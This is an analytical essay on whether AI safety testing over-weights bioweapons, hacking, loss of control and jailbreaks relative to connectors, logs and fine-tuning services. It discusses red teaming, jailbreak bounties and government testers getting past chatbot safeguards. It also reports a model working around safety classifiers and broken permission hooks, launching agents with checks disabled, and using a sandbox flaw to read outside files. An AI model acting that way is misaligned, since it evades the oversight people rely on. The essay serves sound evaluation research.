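# Do AI Safety Evaluations Favour Prestigious Risks over Mundane Ones?

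## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model or product can cause harm, or whether someone can make it do so. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these tests on new models and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a system commonly rely on the reported results instead of running their own evaluations.

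Critics say AI safety testers misdirect their effort by devoting most of it to dangers that get wide public and policy attention: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and jailbreaks (user inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). They say testers give much less attention to plugins, logs, data pipelines and fine-tuning services (paid services that let customers train a developer's model further on their own data), and some suspect that prestige explains the difference. These are three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

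### Models, products and the parts in between

Much of the argument depends on what the tester is testing. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between models, products and systems. A model is a neural network that has learned some behaviour. A product is an application that uses a model, such as a financial analysis tool. A system is the product plus its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineering staff and the users. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that, under the Act, building a general-purpose AI model into an application creates a general-purpose AI *system*.

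The distinction matters because parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. Scale AI, the company behind the red teaming roadmap, likens giving a model new tools to mixing household cleaners that are safe separately. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes partly to control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review, and partly to pilots not being trained to counter its errors. Aerospace standards now require testers to look for system-level faults with system-level tests, but Davis and colleagues find no equivalent for AI.

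A *surface* is a part of an AI system through which harm can enter or leave, such as a chat window, plugin or log store. *Headline surfaces* are the surfaces and capabilities that get public attention, chiefly the four in the critics' list. *Integration pathways* are the ordinary connectors, credentials, logs, fine-tuning services, data pipelines and settings that link a model to data, software and users.

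Several companies usually manage different parts of that machinery. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a developer adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's preferences also shape the answers. Each party typically sees only the part it manages. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors mostly examine either the bare model or the finished application as a black box, and often overlook the components in between.

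### An office assistant that reads email

Suppose a company installs an assistant that answers questions about staff email. A worker asks for a summary of the week's email. Software around the model searches the mailbox, checks which messages the company has put off limits, and pastes the rest into the model's input. The model then writes the summary.

Even if this model refused every request for insults or bomb recipes during a month of testing through the chat window, those tests would not show whether the mailbox check works. If the check fails, the model will summarise a confidential message as competently as any other, because the worker asked for a summary and the model may have no way to tell that it should never have received the message.

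Something similar happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft first identified the problem on 21 January 2026 and blamed a code error. Copilot was picking up messages in the Sent and Draft folders even when they were labelled confidential. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that administrators' controls for keeping the AI away from such material did not work in those two folders. The reports describe an ordinary software fault that involved no attacker or jailbreak.

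The incident monitor of the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, carries a machine-written summary that refers to "privacy breaches" (OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, 2026). Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorised to see", according to TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. Both can be true in a sense, since a product can process data against a company's rules without showing it to a stranger. But it is not clear that the bug caused much *realised harm*, meaning consequences that a real person or organisation suffered, as opposed to a weakness that somebody only demonstrated. The case is therefore weak evidence of damage, though it is good evidence for the mechanism.

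The same kind of assistant can also fail through prompt injection, where it follows instructions hidden in content such as an email as if its user had given them. This failure involves an attacker, and the model's own behaviour is part of the fault. A test for prompt injection would probably have missed the Copilot bug, because the messages contained no hidden instructions. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* similarly says that a tool that tricks an enterprise assistant into emailing out confidential information does not fully capture the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own.

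### How red teaming came to mean prompting

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the adversary and look for failures. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice to a Prussian army war game of 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. They follow it through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams probed classified computer systems in the 1980s. A cybersecurity red team looks for any weakness it can exploit, and may attack the network, walk into the building or send the staff fake emails.

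In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. The challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected afterwards that "red teaming" was coming to mean typing clever prompts. This narrow meaning leaves out much of what a real intruder would try, such as stealing the model or taking data out through a third-party plugin of the kind ChatGPT then offered. CSET also noted that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had described broader practices, so even in 2023 the criticism applied more to the public contest than to the best-resourced companies.

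The complaint has continued since that contest. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop with people from academia, government and industry, reported that most exercises still test individual models in isolation, and attributed this to testers' limited time. It gave the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, where red teaming the language model alone will not reveal failures in the exchange. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise describes prompting, whether manual or automated, as the dominant method.

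Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry a regulator might have comes close to "security theater", because nobody agrees on what the exercise covers. They studied six exercises, including the DEF CON contest and tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some testers with limited time kept probing the same kind of risk because harmful outputs were easy to find there. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release a model. Feffer and colleagues concede that every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

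Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by type of risk. Sixty-nine dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with outputs that they consider unacceptable in any setting, such as private information. The skew is real, but it doesn't quite show that researchers ignore mundane risks, because a paper on coaxing private data out of a chatbot counts among the nineteen even though it involves no plugin or log.

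Majumdar and colleagues come closest to the complaint about integration pathways. They distinguish red teaming of a model from red teaming of the whole system across seven stages, from first idea to retirement. They name most of the parts of the system at issue: data pipelines that organisations often fail to vet until problems appear in production, points where AI components connect to existing software and an attacker can intercept outputs, and operational logs that remain a privacy risk after a system shuts down. They say current practice "overindexes on model-specific behaviors", a judgement they base on citations and their knowledge of the field rather than a count of tests.

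They cite Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) as evidence that current practice is narrow, but the paper is also evidence against that claim. It reports on red teaming more than 100 of the company's products and treats attacks on end-to-end systems as the core of the job, so at least one large developer has a team that tests more than the model itself.

### Three claims in one

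The first part of the claim, *concentration*, is that most safety evaluation effort goes to high-profile risks such as biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and jailbreaks. Counting the tests in system cards, benchmarks and published research can check this. This part gains support if most of the tests cover those risks, and it fails if connectors, stored data and update procedures get comparable attention.

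Some counts already exist, but it is easy to read too much into them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles. It found that 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and only 16.2% the data or input, with some measures assessing both the model and its output. Davis and colleagues, citing this work, put the share that assesses the full system at 3%. However, the main search stopped in August 2023, and nearly half of the measures concern fairness, which involves assessing the model but not any danger a newspaper would call catastrophic. The count therefore supports the claim that measures concentrate on models, but not that they concentrate on headline dangers.

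Davis and colleagues' own review contains a ratio that is similarly easy to misread. Out of 4,259 documents on AI auditing, they found 58 that treat system integration as central. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the 4,259 included 1,443 duplicates and the reviewers also screened out papers that merely use AI to audit something else. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, which is more informative.

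The claim of *neglect* is that integration pathways get too little testing relative to the harm they can cause. Evaluating it requires measuring both, because a low share of tests would not show neglect if the harm were also low. The best supporting evidence would be a series of incidents in which a pathway failed and harmed people because of a fault that a routine check would have caught. Documented testing of those same pathways, or a record of many failures with trivial consequences, would count against the claim.

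Harm is hard to compare, though. Database leaks have already happened, while a biological attack carried out with a model's help is mostly something testers want to prevent, and its absence from the record does not make the risk small. Collections of incidents also have their own biases. Prompt injection belongs partly to both categories, since the hidden instruction arrives through a connector but the model is what fails. Anyone counting tests has to decide where to put it, and that decision could change the result.

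*Prestige* is the hardest claim to test because it concerns motive. If the counts show effort concentrated on biological weapons, testers might have chosen that topic because it brings attention and standing. They might equally have chosen it because a mistake could kill a great many people, because a regulator asked, or because answers in a chat window are easy to score. Any of these motives could produce the same concentration. Telling them apart requires cases where they would lead testers to make different choices, such as a well-known but minor risk, a serious risk that attracts little interest, or a period when publicity rose but the risk did not change.

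Developers' accounts of their own reasons don't particularly support the prestige explanation. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies focus on toxic content because they fear reputational harm, and a third said such content is easier to define and measure than other social impacts. Fear of embarrassment is related to prestige, but a mundane failure such as a data leak can also embarrass a company. The sample was small, and the study covered social impacts such as bias and privacy but not biosecurity tests.

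In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that people focus on models because it is convenient. If safety were a property of the model, companies would know when they could release one, researchers could apply the methods they already have, and lawyers would know whom to blame. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model. This seems hard to deny for at least some kinds of content, and if it is right, part of the focus on models needs no psychological explanation.

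### What nobody publishes

Effort cannot be measured directly in money and hours because developers do not publish testing budgets, and none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied came with a full account of its cost. The number of published tests has to be used instead, but it is a poor measure because tests vary so much in length. Two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while in others crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. These exercises are all called red teaming, and a count of tests would weight them equally.

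Reporting is also inconsistent, according to Ji and Shea-Blymyer in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*. CSET's 2025 account adds that companies have understandable reasons to withhold details, which can expose proprietary data or show attackers where to look. A developer may also report only the tests that policymakers ask about, in which case a count of published tests would exaggerate the share of testing that goes to headline surfaces.

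The other gap in the record matters mostly for judging neglect. Integration pathways are largely ordinary software, which has its own tradition of *conventional security testing*: penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), code audits, certifications, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This work usually happens outside the AI safety team, and most of the results stay private. If a system card doesn't mention log storage, it might be because nobody checked it, or because a security team checks it every week and has never had a reason to report that there.

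A failure also doesn't prove that nobody tested. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none, and the same is true of penetration testing. Microsoft's red team has published its methods for testing whole products, yet Copilot still had the bug. Perhaps no one had tested emails labelled confidential in the Sent folder, or perhaps someone had and a later code change introduced the bug. The public reports don't establish which happened.

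## Biological weapons and jailbreaks: what heavy testing looks like

Developers probably test for biological weapons more elaborately than for any other danger, so this testing is a useful standard for judging how they test connectors, logs and other integration pathways. Anthropic is a good example because it publishes its thresholds, many of its scores and its reasons for each decision.

### From a threshold to a decision

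Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company also uses to comply with Californian and EU rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines both thresholds. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

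A model crosses the known-weapons threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use an existing type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

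Neither definition contains a number, so applying them requires judgement. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company's experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. The definitions can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold since the previous report.

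For much of this work testers use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model is able to do. The simplest evidence comes from automated tests with a mark that Anthropic treats as notable. These are the results for the known-weapons threshold:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
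| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (updated version) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Getting past checks on DNA orders | all 10 cases | 2 | 1 |

Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, but Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the known-weapons threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, had already scored 0.47 on the original version of that test, so the experts' average no longer distinguishes recent models from one another.

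The scores have other problems. Mythos 5 fell short on the first long task because its answers were shorter and often left out small steps that earn marks. Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable. The company also plans to drop the test on DNA orders because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses tasks built on unpublished data, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. One task involves modelling biological sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field, and Mythos 5 scored above their 90th percentile on prediction.

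OpenAI makes a similar effort. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological evaluations for the company's two thresholds, High and Critical. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) picks out several that he had not seen before. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

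Automated tests miss a good deal of what a determined person could do with a model over several days, so Anthropic also pays for expert red teaming. Specialists work through dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given any model a 4. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, so its usefulness evidently depends a good deal on who is asking.

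### Ten chemists, with and without the model

In an uplift trial, some participants work with the model and others without it, and graders compare the results. This addresses a weakness of expert ratings, because an impressed expert may credit the model with things a search engine would also have found.

Anthropic's June card describes one such trial, in chemistry. Ten chemists with PhDs worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded their work on the same 0-to-4 scale that the red teamers used. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, but it reports that the model provided "significant uplift" over the internet-only group and that the overall rating clustered at "moderate". Participants also found arithmetic errors that they had to correct by hand, and the model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

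This is better evidence than a quiz score because it includes people who worked without the model, but it is still weak. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result, and without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much the two groups' results overlapped. Readers probably shouldn't take "significant" in its statistical sense here.

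The card also calls a biology exercise with five teams of three an "uplift trial", but it describes no team that worked without the model. The participants reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all of their plans had critical gaps when examined.

Anthropic said its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might cross the novel-weapons threshold came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to solve a research problem. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested to Anthropic that the model could make up for missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

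When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. With five or six teams, chance explains the reversal at least as well as a small drop in the model's usefulness would.

Larger exercises followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the next version, which covers two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the time without the model. These are estimates by people who had the model, which is weaker evidence than results from people who tried without it. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also ran into operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the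 model.

Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but he objects to how the company reached that conclusion: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He wants to know what score would have led to the opposite decision. That complaint seems fair, since almost any result can be explained away when a threshold has no number. But a fixed number can become outdated. If Anthropic had committed years ago to the experts' average on virology questions, that mark would now give it very little information.

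In its June decision, Anthropic weighed the plant biology result, the sequence tasks and the red teamers' praise against two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, and it often carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold but close to it, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It then added safeguards as though that judgement might be wrong. It also treated the model as having crossed the known-weapons threshold without waiting for proof.

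So the testing may have less influence on the outcome than its volume suggests. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

### Classifiers, and attempts to get past them

Anthropic applies a standard set of protections to a model that it treats as crossing the known-weapons threshold. The most visible are classifiers, programs that screen conversations in real time and intervene when a request falls into a forbidden area. The others are access controls for people exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty, threat monitoring, plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

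In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a Fable 5 classifier goes to an older, weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also applied its expanded biology safeguards to that model, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

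These protections also blocked legitimate work because Anthropic, by its own admission, favoured broad coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. In August 2026 it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Researchers with a legitimate need can still apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has gone beyond publishing test results by restricting its models despite the friction this causes with paying customers.

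Once a developer relies on safeguards, testers have to find out whether users can get round them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak evaluations and for jailbreak attempts over several turns of conversation. Governments also take part. CyberScoop reported that while OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute worked on GPT-5, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and models without guardrails, as well as access to internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and classifiers.

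SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that outside testing can change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It tested the model with the classifiers switched off to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help getting round checks on DNA orders. An early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

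Ordinary users were probably never exposed to that weakness, because every variant with the full safeguards refused the task throughout. The testers found it only because they had removed one layer of safeguards to test the one beneath. The equivalent test for an office assistant that reads email would be to switch off the mailbox filter to see whether anything else stops a confidential message.

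### What a jailbreak is worth

Developers also pay outsiders to break the biology safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions in a fresh chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000 and turned the contest into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

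If prestige drove spending, one might expect OpenAI to pay more for a biology jailbreak than for a serious flaw in its ordinary software. A higher reward for the software flaw would count against the prestige claim. The July announcement refers readers to OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty and Security Bug Bounty but doesn't give their rewards, so it doesn't settle the question. It does show that the company also pays outsiders to look for conventional flaws.

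Even with both figures, the comparison would be rough, because the biology programme pays for one narrowly defined achievement, while security bounties generally cover everything from trivial mistakes to a complete break-in. Rewards also depend on how hard a flaw is to find and what else the finder could do with it. Doubling the reward within a year might mean OpenAI became more worried about universal jailbreaks, or that these became harder to find and the old reward no longer attracted anyone.

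### Covert tests by a government auditor

Chatbots are still not secure despite all this work. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but each chatbot assembled it in less than 12 hours, which GAO judged would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

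The safeguards reacted in every case. The chatbots refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's staff got past these measures with common techniques. All four products would have passed a test that recorded only whether the safeguards triggered.

GAO's scenarios involved conventional attacks, so they don't show whether the biology classifiers would have worked. Anthropic introduced its stricter biology classifiers with Fable 5 in June, after the spring tests. Biology may well now be much better protected than other dangerous subjects, in which case the heavy testing is concentrated on one part of the chat surface.

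Four of the most used chatbots failed in the chat window, which developers, governments and paid outsiders had been probing for years. These results weaken the argument that the chat window has had enough attention and that developers could safely move effort from jailbreaks to plugins and logs. They also make it harder to treat heavy testing as a sign of safety.

### The prevention problem

The public record contains no clear case of a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help. That could mean the risk was always small, or that the safeguards work. We would expect no such cases under either explanation, so their absence doesn't show which is correct.

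Attempts that stop short of an attack provide a little more evidence. The Next Web, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons after an upgrade made it more capable. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The safeguards had therefore let some answers through, but it isn't clear from this how many of the users meant harm, or whether the bans stopped anyone who did.

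The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a case in which intent is just as hard to judge. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got round its biology safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company called these people "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. One could read these facts as a failure of the safeguards or as evidence that the safeguards mostly obstruct legitimate research.

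Uplift trials partly avoid the problem by measuring what a model adds before anyone misuses it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check in the laboratory whether the biological designs in its pre-launch tests would work, so graders judge the plans on paper. A high score might overstate the danger, because practical work fails in ways that a plan doesn't show. A very low score seems less likely to be badly wrong, unless the testers lacked the skill to get the best out of the model. Anthropic did find that performance fell quickly when users steered the model poorly.

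Waiting for better data won't help much either. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology blocks is a weak natural experiment because the company kept the blocks on the most worrying fields. An attack might also happen only once in decades, so nobody would learn much from a few months without one.

Data leaks through integration pathways are common enough that investigators can study real failures and learn which checks would have caught them. Biosecurity testers have no such record and don't want to wait for real failures to create one, so they have reason to test heavily in advance whether or not the subject is prestigious.

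Preventing biological misuse also depends on conventional security. In its June card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. Classifiers and jailbreak tests would not protect against such a theft, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers.

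## What system cards, benchmarks and agent documentation cover

How much safety evaluation appears to focus on prestigious risks depends on which documents one counts. These risks fill most of the safety pages in large developers' system cards, but they are almost absent from the general benchmarks researchers use to compare models. The makers of AI agents (products that answer questions and also carry out tasks with tools) are more likely to document ordinary security than AI safety.

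### Two system cards from the same week

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Their contents lists show which subjects each company gave a heading. The table below compares the two cards on eight surfaces, but uses OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 card for biology, hacking and self-improvement.

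| Surface | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tests with scores, 16 pages | Tests for both of the company's thresholds |
| Offensive hacking | Four named benchmarks and tests of safeguards, 14 pages | Tests for the Critical threshold |
| Loss of control | Tests of behaviour and autonomy, with some rates from internal monitoring, about 61 pages | Tests of alignment, monitorability and self-improvement |
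| Jailbreaks | Multi-turn tests, and attacks on the hacking safeguards | Static and multi-turn tests, 2 pages |
| Prompt injection | Tests in coding, computer use and browsing, 9 pages | Tests, 2 pages |
| Fine-tuned versions | No heading | No heading in the first nine chapters |
| Logs and stored data | No heading | No heading in the first nine chapters |
| Training data | Description of sources, and a 7-page review of training | Description, 1 page |

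The safety chapters of Anthropic's system card run to 125 pages. About 61 of them cover loss of control in a broad sense: the alignment assessment (tests of whether the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), the autonomy tests and an update on alignment risk. Biology and hacking bring the total to 91 pages, or 73%. Five pages of the alignment assessment cover honesty and hallucination, which arguably have little to do with loss of control, but excluding them only lowers the share to 69%.

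OpenAI's card has a similar balance. Alignment and monitorability (how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions) take up 51 of the first 70 pages. The chapters on tests against OpenAI's danger thresholds begin after that.

These two cards do concentrate on a few risks, but biology doesn't take up the largest share. Anthropic gives biology and chemistry about a quarter of the space it gives loss of control. They also get less space than model welfare, which covers whether the model has interests that matter morally and takes up 27 pages outside the safety chapters. Neither the Californian law nor the EU code that Anthropic's compliance framework addresses calls for welfare tests. The company's own interests must therefore explain some of what goes into the card, though this doesn't show that it is seeking prestige.

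Page counts are a crude measure, because a chart or a long extract from a conversation can fill a page, while confirmation that a mailbox filter works could take one line. Layout can't easily explain a difference of 91 pages to nine, but the difference between 16 pages on biology and 14 on hacking probably means nothing.

### Where the integration pathways turn up

About 7% of the safety pages in Anthropic's card cover integration pathways, if prompt injection is counted as one. Prompt injection takes up nearly all the space the card gives to connectors, so counting it as a fault of the model instead would leave almost nothing on integration pathways.

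Anthropic itself makes the "helpful-only" version of its model, so tests of that version don't show what a customer could turn the model into through a fine-tuning service, or whether Anthropic would notice.

Anthropic describes its training data sources and its web crawler, and says it conducts "due diligence" on the data, but doesn't report the results. The three sections of a separate part of the card, headed "Training data review", cover signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would mark it, environments for practising computer use, and cheating and lying during training. These concern bad habits that the model might pick up, so I would place them nearer to loss of control than to data pipeline security.

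Ordinary components do appear elsewhere in the cards, usually as part of the setting for a test of the model's behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the software that decides whether an action needs approval. In very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outside partner also saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

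Both incidents appear in the alignment chapter, which covers what the model did when a barrier failed. A conventional security tester would also want to know why the hooks were broken and how many others were. OpenAI's card has a comparable test called "Broken Search Tool". It is listed under avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so it presumably checks whether the model admits that the tool failed, not the tool's reliability.

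This may be how mundane surfaces get into system cards. Mowshowitz's list of sections in Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 includes one on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download shared code. Anthropic's September card has no such heading. Package registries are mundane software, but here too the test is of the model's conduct.

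Developers may also document integration pathways outside the system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for those models, lists data privacy among its topics. A count based only on system cards would miss anything published in launch pages, privacy policies and security documents.

### Who runs the tests, and which numbers they publish

Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations itself. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own, was one of the outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 for biological misuse. These organisations specialise in dangers that the system cards already cover at length, so their involvement makes the results more credible but does little to broaden the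 coverage.

Developers can also disclose very different amounts under the same heading. VentureBeat compared what three developers published about prompt injection and related tests around the time of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Outsiders had tested all three developers' models, but only one developer had published how an attacker's success rate changed between one attempt and 200, or how results differed with safeguards on and off.

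Developers can omit important figures even on heavily covered subjects such as jailbreaks. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for security flaws, jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card for that model had no equivalent figures.

Some tests also leave out protections that users would have. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results are weak evidence of whether the finished product is safe. But it ran some tests of Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

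In conversations over several turns, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. We would expect this if Anthropic had worked hardest on biology, so it is one hint that the attention a risk gets affects how well a model handles it. But this is a single comparison between two models, and scores on separate subjects often move in different directions.

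Subjects tend to keep their headings from one system card to the next. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, repeats many of the original's headings, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and adds a mental health benchmark. Repeating a test lets OpenAI compare each model with the last, and the staff already know how to run it. A first test of stored logs would have neither advantage. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks caution also plays a part, because many items have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong". Habit and self-protection could both keep evaluations concentrated on the same risks, whether or not anyone involved cares about prestige.

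### Why general benchmarks give the opposite answer

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examines how well common benchmarks match the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six of these benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that concern the EU. About 1.7% of the questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to offensive hacking and 0.4% to loss of control.

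Taken at face value, these figures contradict the critics, since three of the four headline risk areas together make up less than 3% of the questions. Far more questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. The study found no questions on some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control, such as evading human oversight.

But most general benchmarks are designed to measure knowledge and reasoning, and counting their questions gives specialist safety tests almost no weight. For example, OpenAI based a biological test on 21 unpublished experiments, each of which may have taken a laboratory months. Adding 21 questions to a collection of 194,955 would raise the biological share by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Anthropic's trial with ten chemists would add nothing to the count, because it contained no benchmark questions. Developers also keep many specialist tests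 private.

Readers could also overestimate how much biosecurity testing the 1.7% represents. It comes to roughly 3,300 questions, but a question can touch on a dangerous subject without measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm. Answering a textbook question about viruses, for example, is much easier than planning an attack.

*Bench-2-CoP* therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a regulator who relied on general benchmarks would learn very little about catastrophic risks. The study can't show whether connectors or log stores get enough testing, because its categories describe what a model can do or tends to do, not faults in the surrounding software such as a leaking database.

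### Thirty agents, and mostly blank safety fields

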